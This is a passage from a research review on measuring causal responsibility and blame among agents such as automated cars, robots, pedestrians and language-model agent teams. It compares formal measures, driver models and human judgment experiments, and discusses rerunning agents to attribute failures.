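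The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs we use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it harms people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given the doctor's actual beliefs, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high. His beliefs after the death give yet another value. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have treated each of these three sets of beliefs as relevant.

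If blame is based on the agent's actual beliefs, the right behavioural model is the one the agent had, even if it was false. An engineer might be able to read a robot's model from the part of its program that predicts what pedestrians will do, but we would have to ask a person about theirs or guess.

### What the agents' policies were

Friedenberg and Halpern extended this kind of analysis to several agents by using the Shapley value to distribute blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value but starts from policies instead of beliefs.

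In their example, two automated cars approach a junction in the snow. If car 1 brakes, it still fails to stop 20 percent of the time. Car 2 fails to stop 60 percent of the time. They crash if neither stops. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash if the group's members follow their policies and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely. If both cars have a policy of never braking, the results are:

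| Cars that follow their policies | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.12 |
| Car 1 only | 0.60 |
| Car 2 only | 0.20 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Car 1 adds 0.48 to the probability if it joins the group first and 0.80 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 0.64. Car 2 adds 0.08 or 0.40, so its share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because the cars couldn't have removed the remaining 0.12 risk even by braking together.

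Car 1 gets the larger share because its brakes work better, so by not braking it gave up the better chance of avoiding the crash. If car 2 could stop every time, the same calculation would give car 1 a share of 0.4 and car 2 0.6. This fits Mu and Najib's view that a car that could certainly have avoided the collision should bear more of the responsibility.

So far the calculation doesn't need a behavioural model, because "never brake" could also describe what the cars did on one recorded occasion. The policy affects the result when it involves chance. Suppose each car brakes half the time, but on this occasion neither brakes and they crash. The recorded actions are the same as before, but the shares fall to 0.28 for car 1 and 0.08 for car 2.

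The lower shares make sense as a judgement of the policies, since these lead to a crash 48 percent of the time instead of every time. But they seem wrong as a judgement of the crash itself, because a car that didn't brake is no less a cause of the crash even if it was likely to brake on another day. Similarly, a driver who ran a red light would have a poor defence in court if they said they usually stop. Shares of this kind are more useful to a company comparing two control programs than to an investigator explaining a single crash.

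Mu and Najib also give a yes-or-no test. An agent is responsible if it belongs to a group whose policies guarantee the outcome, while the policies of the other members alone don't. Both cars are responsible under this test if they never brake. If they brake half the time, neither is responsible, because no group's policies guarantee a crash. Both still have a positive share, so the test and the shares can give different results on whether an agent is responsible.

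Policies become more important when an interaction has several steps. Suppose a car swerves in front of a van, the van driver brakes two seconds later, and a cyclist behind the van has to leave the road. To work out what would have happened to the cyclist without the swerve, we need to know what the van driver would have done. FeAR looks at each time window separately, so it doesn't need to know this, but it also can't trace the swerve's effect on the cyclist. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study responsibility in decentralised decision processes, where agents act over many steps and each sees only part of the situation. An early action can change what the other agents observe and do later, so the analyst needs to know their policies to trace its effects.

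### Counting histories or weighting them

Known policies also make it possible to test what equal weights do to a responsibility measure. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, define three types of causal responsibility:

- Active: the others could not have prevented the outcome, but the agent could have by acting differently.
- Passive: the outcome would not have occurred if the agent had acted differently while everyone else did the same as before.
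- Contributive: the agent belongs to a group whose actions together led to the outcome, and the group could not have brought it about without that agent.

Passive responsibility is the closest to individual FeAR, because both keep the other agents' actions fixed.

Mu and Oren then measure the amount of each type in three ways. The proportional measure is the fraction of histories (possible sequences of states and actions) in which the relevant condition holds. The probabilistic measure is the total probability of those histories. The entropy measure depends on how quickly the number of such histories grows as they get longer.

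The test case is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cooperates with a probability of 0.75. One round has four possible histories, so counting gives each a weight of 1/4. But the probability of mutual defection is only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and that of mutual cooperation is about 0.56. If an agent's responsibility depends on such histories, the choice between counting them and weighting them by probability will affect it.

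Mu and Oren report that the three measures give very different results. This is directly relevant to FeAR, which counts options the way the proportional measure counts histories. We can't infer from this result how large the difference would be in a corridor, where people have many more options and some are very unlikely.

The probabilistic measure also has a weakness: over long periods, it can fail to distinguish an easy rule from a hard one. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time. One rule demands success at every step, and another demands it only once in every hundred steps. The second rule is far easier to follow, but if the process runs forever, the probability of never breaking it falls to zero, as it does for the first. The entropy measure still distinguishes the rules because many more histories satisfy the easier one.

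### How much the human contributed

Douer and Meyer use information theory to assess whether a person working with an automated system makes any difference in practice. George and colleagues describe this work as measuring the comparative causal responsibility of humans by quantifying their influence on an outcome.

A simple version of the idea compares two amounts of uncertainty. We take the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the machine's output, and divide it by the uncertainty we had at the start:

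human share = uncertainty about the outcome, given the machine's output / uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose a scanner flags half of all parcels, and a guard decides which ones to open. If he opens exactly the flagged parcels, the scanner's output determines the outcome, and his share of the responsibility is 0. If he ignores the scanner and opens half the parcels for his own reasons, the output doesn't help us predict what he does, and his share is 1. If he follows the scanner nine times out of ten, whatever it indicates, his share is 0.47.

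Option counting gives the same result in all these cases, because the guard can always open a parcel or leave it closed. It can't distinguish a guard who checks the scanner's results from one who has stopped thinking about them. This is a serious omission for an airport that claims to have a human in control, and the only way to fix it is to find out how often the guard goes against the scanner's recommendation.

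But the human share measures how poorly the machine's output predicts the outcome, which isn't always what we care about. A guard who ignores the scanner and tosses a coin has a share of 1. A guard who always does the opposite of what it recommends, out of spite, has a share of 0, because its recommendation perfectly predicts his choice. A guard who follows the scanner out of habit was still free to overrule it. Someone who wants to know whether he should have done so needs a norm, as FeAR does.

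### Learning responsibility from traffic

The measures described so far assume that someone already knows the beliefs, policies or probabilities. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead infer responsibility from recordings of people driving. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, they treat safety as a joint task and estimate how much of it each driver takes on.

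They first define a safety margin for each pair of cars. They project both cars one second ahead, assuming that neither accelerates nor turns, and take the smallest distance between them minus a minimum gap. The margin may shrink, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to do so. Keeping to this limit requires a certain total effort from the drivers. Each driver's requirement is:

driver's contribution to the margin ≥ equal share of the total effort + γ

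The adjustment γ is positive if the driver has to do more than an equal share and negative if the driver can do less. The adjustments must add up to at least zero, so the pair stays safe if both drivers meet their requirements.

A neural network estimates γ from the cars' positions and speeds and an image of the road. Cosner and colleagues trained it on recordings from the Seaport district of Boston in the nuScenes dataset, looking for values of γ that the recorded drivers satisfied. The recordings don't show whether a driver who slowed down had to or wanted to, so Cosner and colleagues favour the largest γ that the recorded actions still satisfy. A larger γ permits fewer actions, which makes the recorded action more probable among those that remain, so a kind of option counting also helps to fit the learned measure.

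The results mostly match ordinary expectations. A driver who follows another car has more responsibility for avoiding a collision than the driver in front. A car waiting at an intersection has high responsibility for staying out of the way of one already crossing.

Cosner and colleagues then used the learned responsibility shares to correct a deliberately pushy driving program in simulation. They compared three versions of the correction: one that guards against the worst the other drivers could do, one that gives everyone an equal share, and one that uses the learned shares.

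| Result | Worst case | Equal shares | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (their metric) | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The version with learned shares was as safe as the cautious version and made almost as much progress as the equal one. However, the simulation covered only 120 scenarios. If the safety percentages are percentages of scenarios, the learned version had one violation and the equal version had three, which is weak evidence for a difference.

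Cosner and colleagues also analysed two crashes. In one, a car runs into another from behind at an intersection. Under the learned values, the car behind had to do more and repeatedly fell short, so they hold it responsible. In the other, a car turns onto a road and a car already on that road keeps accelerating until they collide. Cosner and colleagues call the turn irresponsible but consider the accelerating car ultimately culpable. They admit that this reading is subjective and that others are possible.

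These verdicts can show what FeAR can't, which is whether a driver did less for safety than drivers in that position usually do. But they take the usual effort as the standard. If most drivers in Boston expected others to brake for them, the network would learn a lower standard, and a driver who forced others to brake might meet it.

### How much of its own plan an agent gives up

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, use a different definition. They define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action to keep others safe. Each agent has an action it would choose if it could ignore the others. If those actions would together be unsafe, the model looks for the safe combination with the lowest total cost:

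total cost = sum over agents of γ × (departure from the desired action)²

(The full version adds small terms that make the problem easier to solve.) Here a large γ heavily penalizes an agent for departing from its plan, so it means *less* responsibility, the reverse of its meaning in Cosner and colleagues' work.

Suppose two robots meet head-on and must together reduce their closing speed by 1 metre per second. If the first has a γ of 0.8 and the second has 0.2, the optimal solution is for the first to slow by 0.2 metres per second and the second by 0.8. Learning reverses this calculation. If we see the robots slow by those amounts, and know what each would otherwise have done, we can infer that the second took most of the responsibility.

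Remy and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' desired actions are usually unknown, and they wrote them by hand. They applied the method to recordings of pairs of human drivers swapping lanes in a simulator. In runs where a faster car came from behind and overtook, the model correctly gave more responsibility to the slower car, which had yielded. In runs where both cars started side by side at the same speed, sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other. The model gave these drivers equal responsibility regardless of their positions, which describes the average but doesn't show that one driver usually yields.

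*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* addresses this problem by estimating a probability for each possible division of responsibility. In a synthetic test, each of two agents took on most of the responsibility half the time. The new model recovered both patterns instead of averaging them.

The researchers then used five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection from the INTERACTION dataset, which gave about 30,000 data points. They assumed that every driver wanted to go at 10 metres per second, the highest speed in the scene. Since nobody can observe the true division of responsibility, they tested whether the model's values could predict where the cars would be over the next second:

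| Method of prediction | Average error | Predictions off by more than 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Every driver follows the desired course | 0.41 m | 49.3% |
| Responsibility model, five versions | 0.18–0.22 m | 8.7–10.1% |
| Similar network that predicts actions directly | 0.14 m | 1.3% |

The responsibility model does much better than the assumption that drivers do whatever they want. This may be due more to a poor assumption about what drivers want than to the value of modelling responsibility, because most cars in the recordings kept a constant speed, while the assumed desire makes any car below its desired speed accelerate.

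Comparing the five versions adds to this doubt, because it suggests that a model can predict movement well without learning how people divide responsibility. Two of the versions gave every car the same responsibility in every scene, so they learned nothing about who gives way to whom. These two had the smallest average errors of the five, although their predictions were off by more than a metre slightly more often.

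The best evidence that the other versions learned something comes from individual scenes. In one, a blue car is crossing the intersection, a red car is waiting for it, and a green car arrives last. The model assigns the blue car little responsibility throughout. Its estimate of how the red and green cars will divide responsibility is uncertain at first, and it assigns more to the green car as that car approaches. Most drivers would see the situation the same way, but this is one scene, and the researchers chose it as a useful case.

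### Why the numbers are not rival estimates

These definitions can give very different results, as in the case of the robot that turned across a pedestrian's path. Suppose the robot wanted to turn and the pedestrian wanted to walk on at the same pace. The robot turned as planned and she slowed down. Under the definition of Remy and colleagues, she took on nearly all the responsibility, because only she gave up her plan. Under FeAR, the robot's value on her is 0.3 and her value on the robot is −0.1.

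There is no contradiction, because "responsibility" has two everyday meanings. The pedestrian took responsibility for avoiding a collision, and the robot was responsible for taking away some of her options. An insurer who confused the two would hold the pedestrian liable for avoiding the collision.

The other measures differ from FeAR in similar ways:

| Measure | What it compares the agent's conduct with | What a high responsibility value means |
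|---|---|---|
| FeAR | A norm | The agent left another fewer options than the norm would have |
| Degree of blame | Other actions, in the situations the agent thought possible | The agent could expect its action to be decisive |
| Mu and Najib | The safest conduct available | The agent's policy makes a bad outcome more likely |
| Human share | The machine's output | The machine's output alone predicts the outcome poorly |
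| Cosner and colleagues | An equal share of the safety effort | Drivers in this position usually do more than an equal share |
| Remy and colleagues | The agent's desired action | The agent gives up much of its own plan for others |

The learned measures describe what people do, whereas FeAR compares an action with what an agent ought to do. If pedestrians got used to stepping aside for robots, a model trained on new recordings would assign them more responsibility for avoiding collisions, while FeAR values calculated with a fixed norm would stay the same. A designer who wants a robot to fit people's habits needs the learned measure, but it would be a poor guide for someone who thinks those habits are unfair.

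FeAR can use "keep your speed and direction" as its baseline. A learned measure can use it as the desired action, but there it is a guess about what the agent wants.

In 2023, George and colleagues wrote that "no straightforward comparison can be made" between FeAR and other models of causal responsibility. Other models usually assign responsibility for events and use the probabilities of actions over a sequence of steps, whereas FeAR concerns another agent's state at a single moment. George and colleagues called for methods to compare such different measures, and objected that responsibility terms learned from driving data are not grounded in the definitions used in ethics and philosophy. Remy and colleagues also left a more rigorous comparison of responsibility definitions to future work.

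If FeAR and a learned measure were run on the same recordings, a low correlation between them wouldn't show that either was wrong. A more informative test would keep FeAR's list of options but replace the equal weights with how often people in the recordings choose each option. Any difference from the original FeAR value would then come entirely from the behavioural model.

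## How much do errors in a behavioural model change the result?

A small error in a behavioural model can double the responsibility assigned to an agent that nearly always behaves well. In Mu and Najib's example of two cars in the snow, car 1's share of responsibility is proportional to how often it doesn't brake. If both cars actually brake nine times out of ten, car 1's share is 0.05. An analyst who has seen only a few of its approaches might estimate that it brakes eight times out of ten, which would raise its share to 0.10.

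A small error in the estimate of how often car 1 brakes puts the estimate of how often it doesn't brake off by a factor of two. Car 2's share also rises a little, although the analyst made no mistake about car 2. If car 1 really braked only one time in ten, an error of the same size would change its share by 11 percent. Such errors therefore have the largest effect on the agents that deserve the least blame.

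### Blame under uncertain policies

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied this problem in simulated teams. They start from the team's loss, which is the gap between the best result it could have achieved and the result its policies achieve on average. They then divide the loss among the agents, for instance with the Shapley value. (For the two cars, this gives the same shares as Mu and Najib's method.)

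In one simulation, two agents steer a single figure across a grid with dangerous squares. One agent chooses the moves, and the other can override them but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the other, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path and earn a reward when they split evenly. The researchers knew the true policies, so they could add random errors and compare the resulting blame with the correct amount. The faulty estimates typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty, probably because a random error has more room to make a good policy look worse than to make it look better.

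Their remedy is a rule they call Blackstone consistency, after the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The analyst considers every policy that fits the data, calculates the agent's blame under each, and uses the lowest value. If the data on car 1 fit any braking rate from 65 to 95 percent, its share of the blame is 0.02, less than the 0.05 it deserves. If the range went up to 100 percent, its share would be zero.

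As long as the true policies are among those considered, this rule never assigns an agent too much blame. But it leaves part of the team's loss unassigned, and in the simulations that part grew as uncertainty about the policies increased. A milder rule uses, for every agent, the plausible set of policies with which the team does best. The total blame is then never too high, but a single agent can still get too much. A simpler measure counts only how much each agent could have improved the result by changing its own policy alone. Its cautious version assigned no blame to anyone, even when the uncertainty was fairly small.

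The grid simulation also covers errors in an agent's own model of its partner. The agent that can override moves decides when to do so by predicting what the other agent will do. Under the Shapley value, it doesn't get the least blame when its prediction is accurate, although it should, because the team then performs best. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this if it also assigns the whole loss, treats equal contributions equally and gives no blame to agents who made no difference. A company that penalised its robots by their Shapley shares could therefore penalise a robot less for misjudging its partner than for predicting its partner's actions accurately.

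### Driver models in simulated crashes

Crash researchers can't look up a human driver's policy, so they use driver models. In a counterfactual simulation, they take a recorded crash or near-crash and calculate what would have happened with a different driver response or with a safety system in the car. Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, used recordings from SHRP2, a large study of volunteers driving on American roads, and found that the choice of driver model greatly affects how beneficial a safety system appears. They considered most other parts of such simulations, such as vehicle and sensor models, more mature than the models of what drivers do in the last seconds before a crash.

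An error of half a second in a model's reaction time can change whether an investigator concludes that an attentive driver would have avoided an obstacle. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might brake at 7.6 metres per second squared and stop just short of the obstacle. If its driver had reacted half a second later, the car would have travelled another 10 metres before braking and hit the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 44 kilometres an hour.

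Fitting a model to recordings doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested a published driver model on 3,279 lane changes by human drivers in fairly heavy motorway traffic. It trained the model on each lane change and then tested it in the same situation. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 percent of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. This was only one model, so the failure rate may not apply to others. But the test was easy because it reused the training data, and new situations would presumably be harder.

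### The "competent and careful" driver

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver as guidance on whether a person could have prevented a given crash. The automated car should have avoided the crash if the model avoids it in a simulation, but the crash can count as unpreventable if the model crashes too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) suggests that "careful" can mean noticing risks in time and "competent" can mean driving very well, a skill best measured in critical situations.

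Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models in such situations. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from SHRP2 in which a slower car cut in from the next lane. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. The other car always followed its recorded path.

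One of the models uses fixed thresholds. It starts to react when the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from a collision. The other model, based on fuzzy logic, predicts both cars' paths and brakes harder when the danger is greater.

| Result | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
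| Timing compared with the human driver | Later in 27 of 34 events | Earlier in 28 of 38 events |
| Median difference | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

(The threshold model didn't brake at all in the other four events, and none of them ended in a crash.)

If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The threshold model failed to prevent three of these, and in all three the other car moved sideways quickly. The model can't react to that speed, because its delay is the same however fast the other car moves over.

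This comparison unfairly favours the human drivers, since the researchers only used events in which the drivers avoided a crash. The advantage is probably small, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original set were crashes. The sample also included many young drivers, and Olleja and colleagues think its drivers were about as safe as average or somewhat less safe. A truly competent driver should have braked earlier than these drivers did, so the threshold model's delay is hard to justify.

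It is harder to say whether the fuzzy model brakes too early, because we expect a careful driver to react before an average one. But few people would call it competent to brake more than two seconds before the human driver, as the model did in five events, or to brake for a car that was still two lanes away, as it did in one.

In the three events where the threshold model crashed, that model implies that a crash was unpreventable. The fuzzy model implies that it was preventable, and the real drivers did prevent it. Both models are official, so an automated car that crashed in one of these events could be blamed under the fuzzy model but not under the threshold model.

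A reference driver is partly a norm, which recordings of what people do can't refute. But Regulation 157 justifies its standard by what a competent and careful human could do, which can be tested against recordings. The same applies to a FeAR baseline if it is defended on the grounds that people can reasonably be expected to follow it.

### Which agent made the team fail?

This is less of a problem with software agents, because a developer can run them again instead of guessing what they would have done. Researchers have tried this with teams of language models in which, for example, one agent plans, another searches the web and a third checks the result. When a team fails, they want to know which agent was responsible and at which step. They often define the decisive step as the earliest one where a single correction would have turned the failure into a success.

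Much of this research starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. *AgenTracer* reports that the reasoning models of the time generally attributed failures with less than 10 percent accuracy. But Who&When records only what the agents wrote, not what they were given to read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 percent of its 184 failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs.

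TraceElephant, a new benchmark, contains 220 failures from three systems, with complete records and software that can be rerun. Given the correct answer to the task, the best method that only reads the records identified the responsible agent in 65.9 percent of cases and the decisive step in 30.3 percent. To test whether rerunning the system helps, another method proposes likely steps from the records, reruns the system from those points and checks what changes.

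| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Reading complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Reading complete records and rerunning | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Based on the figures for each system, rerunning produced about six more correct steps and two more correct agents among the 220 failures. This is a small improvement, much smaller than the gain from seeing the agents' inputs. The models compared, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer current, so absolute accuracy may well be higher now.

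The benchmark may also understate the value of rerunning, because it counts an answer as correct only if it matches the decisive step chosen by human experts. The experts' first independent judgements agreed only moderately well (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If a rerun shows that changing step 12 would have saved the task but the experts chose step 9, the method gets no credit, even though its repair works.

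Rerunning can also create examples with known answers. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only errors that turned success into failure, so we know that each error caused the failure. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than those agents make on their own. *AgenTracer* uses replays and inserted faults to train a small model, which beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent. Rerunning may therefore be more useful for training an investigator than for helping one with a particular case.

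Running code can help answer a related question: whether the agent or a faulty test caused a failure. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, the best automated judge could run code and tests, and it agreed closely with human reviewers (0.833 on a similar scale), but the benefit of running code depended on which model was judging. The judge didn't rerun the agents, so this result doesn't show that knowing the agents' policies helps.

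### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by rerunning the agent, without relying on human labels. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. *ReplayRCA* then restores the situation just before that step and lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement and five times from its original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try anyway. The score is the difference between the two success rates. If the agent succeeds four times with the replacement (80 percent) and once without it (20 percent), the diagnosis scores 60 points.

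The researchers tested 13 recent models on 62 failures by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. The best model averaged 51.3 points, but its lead over the others was too small to rule out chance. There were five failures that no model repaired. The researchers had selected failures that the agents made repeatedly, so the results may not apply to occasional ones.

Canale and Soulis also cite research showing that always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 percent of the time on existing benchmarks. In their own test, forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. This suggests that some benchmarks reward naming the last step even though doing so doesn't help much with repairs. But their score is also limited, because an action can rescue the task without correcting the original cause of the failure. A later agent might save a task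 that an earlier one nearly ruined, and a responsibility measure should still be able to identify the earlier agent.

### Rerunning the right agent

The result also depends on which agent finishes the task. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) studied failures by a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. For each failure, they listed several possible replacement actions and measured how much each would raise the small model's chance of success. They then compared ways of choosing the best one.

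Choosing with the small model's own reruns raised the success probability by 0.71 compared with choosing at random. The gain was 0.25 smaller when the reruns came from Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family. More reruns of the larger model hardly helped, and twenty per option did no better than two by the small model. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model's reruns gave a gain of 0.16, and using the larger model's instead reduced it by 0.07.

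In one example, the best repair for the small model was to go to the fridge at the start. The larger model already succeeded from that point without the repair, so its reruns showed no benefit. Using a more capable model as a stand-in can therefore hide the mistakes that matter for a weaker agent. Presumably the same problem arises when an investigator uses a model of an expert driver to stand in for a learner.

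Even an updated version of the same agent can be a poor substitute. After one round of further training on successful repairs, using the new version's reruns to choose repairs for the old version lost 0.55 to 0.60. Reruns of the original model also led to worse choices when it always picked its most likely output instead of sampling as it normally does. The losses were smaller where there was less to gain. In a customer service test, choosing with a larger model's reruns lost 0.03, but choosing well gained only 0.10.

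These experiments concern repairs, not responsibility, but both depend on what would have happened after a different action. If a company updates its delivery robots after an accident and then uses the new software to investigate, it could believe that it knows the policy and still reach the wrong conclusion about the old robot.

Restoring a saved state can also introduce errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so the agent's behaviour couldn't vary. Restored copies of a state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. This happened because the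 saved state didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all the copies matched the original run.

So agreement between reruns doesn't show that they match the original run. In this test the final grade was the same every time, so the error would matter more to someone tracing individual steps than to someone who only wants to know whether the task succeeds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend measuring how well an unchanged rerun reproduces the original before drawing conclusions from a changed one.

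Exact replay may be impossible with language models that run on another company's servers. A developer can instead run each version many times and compare the success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this by resampling a step under the same policy and measuring how the outcomes change. So far its validation uses synthetic cases where the true cause is known.

### Known, estimated and guessed policies

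How far we can trust a model-based measure depends on where the policy comes from.

**The policy is known.** The analyst has the agent's actual software, including the version, settings and instructions it used at the time, and can rerun it in the same situation. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from chance, and more reruns reduce it. But if the agent is a robot and the result depends on how a pedestrian would have reacted to a different turn, the analyst still needs a model of the pedestrian, and errors in that model can make the result wrong.

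**When the policy is estimated from ample data**, the analyst can give a range instead of a single value. Suppose car 1 braked in 90 of 100 recorded approaches and we know car 2's policy. The usual 95 percent range for car 1's braking rate is about 84 to 96 percent, so its share lies between 0.02 and 0.08. With 10,000 approaches and the same braking rate, the range for its share shrinks to between 0.047 and 0.053. This works only if the recordings show the same car, or similar ones, in similar snow. Ten thousand approaches on a dry road would also give a narrow range, but it could be wrong for snow. The lane-change test also shows that a model needs checking against behaviour in the relevant situations, however much data went into it.

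When the policy is guessed, there is no reliable range, so the Blackstone rule cannot guarantee that nobody gets too much blame. An analyst can still run the calculation with several very different guesses and keep only the conclusions that hold under all of them. If a car blocks a cyclist's whole path, for example, the car makes a difference under every plausible model of the cyclist. But if the conclusion changes when the cyclist is assumed to brake half a second later, it mostly reflects the analyst's guess.

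## Do people judge responsibility by what they expected agents to do?

People judge responsibility partly by what they expected an agent to do, but also by what the agent intended, how much it did, and what would otherwise have happened. FeAR captures some of this, because its baseline is the action expected of the acting agent. But it doesn't account for what the affected agent was likely to do, so it should differ from people's judgments in predictable cases.

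### A shared car that arrives late

Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied a simulated commute in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*. A driver, Jane, and an AI system share a car on a small grid and have to reach her workplace in time. Jane knows which roads are closed, the AI knows where traffic is congested, and neither knows about accidents. At one point the AI asks Jane who should drive the rest of the way, and she decides.

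Fifty people watched 16 commutes, all of which ended late, and rated the responsibility of Jane and the AI from 0 to 100. The commutes came in pairs with the same drive and decisions but slightly different maps, which the researchers mirrored so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs. In one commute of each pair, the car would have arrived on time if Jane had decided differently, and in the other it would have been late anyway. People rated Jane's responsibility about 6.5 points higher when a different decision would have prevented the delay, but the plausible range for this difference (−0.8 to 13.8) includes zero.

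The researchers' model of Jane's responsibility combines the probability that she would have made the other decision with the probability that it would have succeeded. In the model, Jane tends to choose whichever option she believes is more likely to work. The model's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long she drove.

The model's success seems to come mostly from accounting for how expected Jane's decision was. A version with only the first probability predicted people's answers almost as well as the full model, while a version with only the second did worst of the six the researchers compared. But because the simulated Jane is nearly rational, a decision counts as unexpected mainly if it looked unwise given what she knew. The experiment therefore can't show whether people compared her decision with what they thought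 she would do or with what they thought she should do, and it supports FeAR's use of a baseline about as well as it supports a behavioural model.

How long the AI drove best predicted people's ratings of the AI (0.96, against 0.64 for the researchers' model), although these ratings varied little. Participants also disagreed. How long Jane drove was the best predictor for 21 of the 50, and the full model was best for only three. A measure can therefore closely match the average judgment but very few individuals' judgments.

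In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) modelled responsibility in three experiments using what an action reveals about a person and how close it came to deciding the outcome. An unexpected action earned more credit if it suggested the person would perform well in future, and less if it suggested they would perform badly. For example, a driver who suddenly swerves around a child may have quick reflexes, or may swerve at random and have been lucky this time. FeAR would give both swerves the same value.

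### What the affected agent would have done

The experiments closest to FeAR's setting are in Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg's *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*. One agent, Red, has limited time to reach a star on a grid. Another, Blue, can move boxes into or out of Red's way.

In the first experiment, 200 people in four groups of 50 watched 30 scenes. One group rated what Blue intended, another rated whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, a third rated Blue's effort and the last rated Blue's responsibility. The second experiment had 150 people and 24 scenes, and left out effort. Its agents reasoned about each other, so Blue could pick up a box as if to help and then leave it where it was, which forced Red to turn back. The table shows how well different factors predicted the average responsibility ratings:

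| Factors | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and what would have happened without Blue | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| What would have happened without Blue only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features, such as steps taken and the outcome | 0.65 | 0.50 |

FeAR is designed to leave out intention, so its correlation with ratings like these would probably be modest even if it measured causation perfectly. The more serious difference between FeAR and people's judgments concerns what would have happened without Blue. In two scenes of the first experiment, Blue deliberately blocked Red's way. People held Blue more responsible in the scene where Red would otherwise have reached the star than in the one where Red would have failed anyway.

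Telling these scenes apart requires predicting Red's route. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, Red repeats its real path for a while, then heads for the star in its usual, slightly random way. FeAR includes neither Red's goal nor its usual way of moving, so it would be the same in both scenes if Blue removed the same share of Red's options.

This suggests that people would probably hold the robot that blocks the left side of a corridor more responsible for a pedestrian's path if she always walks on the left than if she always walks on the right. However, this extrapolates from the experiments, whose participants judged success or failure, not a change of path. Wu and colleagues point out that Blue can change how Red succeeds without changing whether Red succeeds, and that responsibility may also depend on this. FeAR applies to the path itself, so it might capture something that their model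 misses.

A third experiment tested whether people's judgments depend on what the affected agent should have expected. A hundred people judged scenes in which Red failed, and half of these people had first seen the same two agents interact in an earlier round. Those who had seen the earlier round gave Red an average responsibility of 72.7 out of 100 and Blue 49.9. Those who hadn't gave Red 44.0 and Blue 59.5. In half of the scenes, Blue had blocked Red in exactly the same way before, so people apparently thought Red should have expected it. Both groups judged the same moves, so FeAR would be the same for both, including Red's value for its own trajectory.

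### Stand-ins and large majorities

People may also hold an agent less responsible if someone else would have done the same thing. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) simulate what would have happened if another person had taken the agent's place. Their model predicts more responsibility for people who are harder to replace. They tested it in three experiments, each with 50 people judging agents and 50 judging objects. In *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’*, they report that they did not randomly assign participants to these groups, which makes comparisons between agents and objects less secure.

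Suppose a second robot is waiting to make the same turn if the first one doesn't. The replacement model assigns the first robot less responsibility for blocking the pedestrian. The FeAR calculation keeps the second robot where it was, so the first robot's value stays the same. If both robots turn and block the same options, each has a FeAR of zero.

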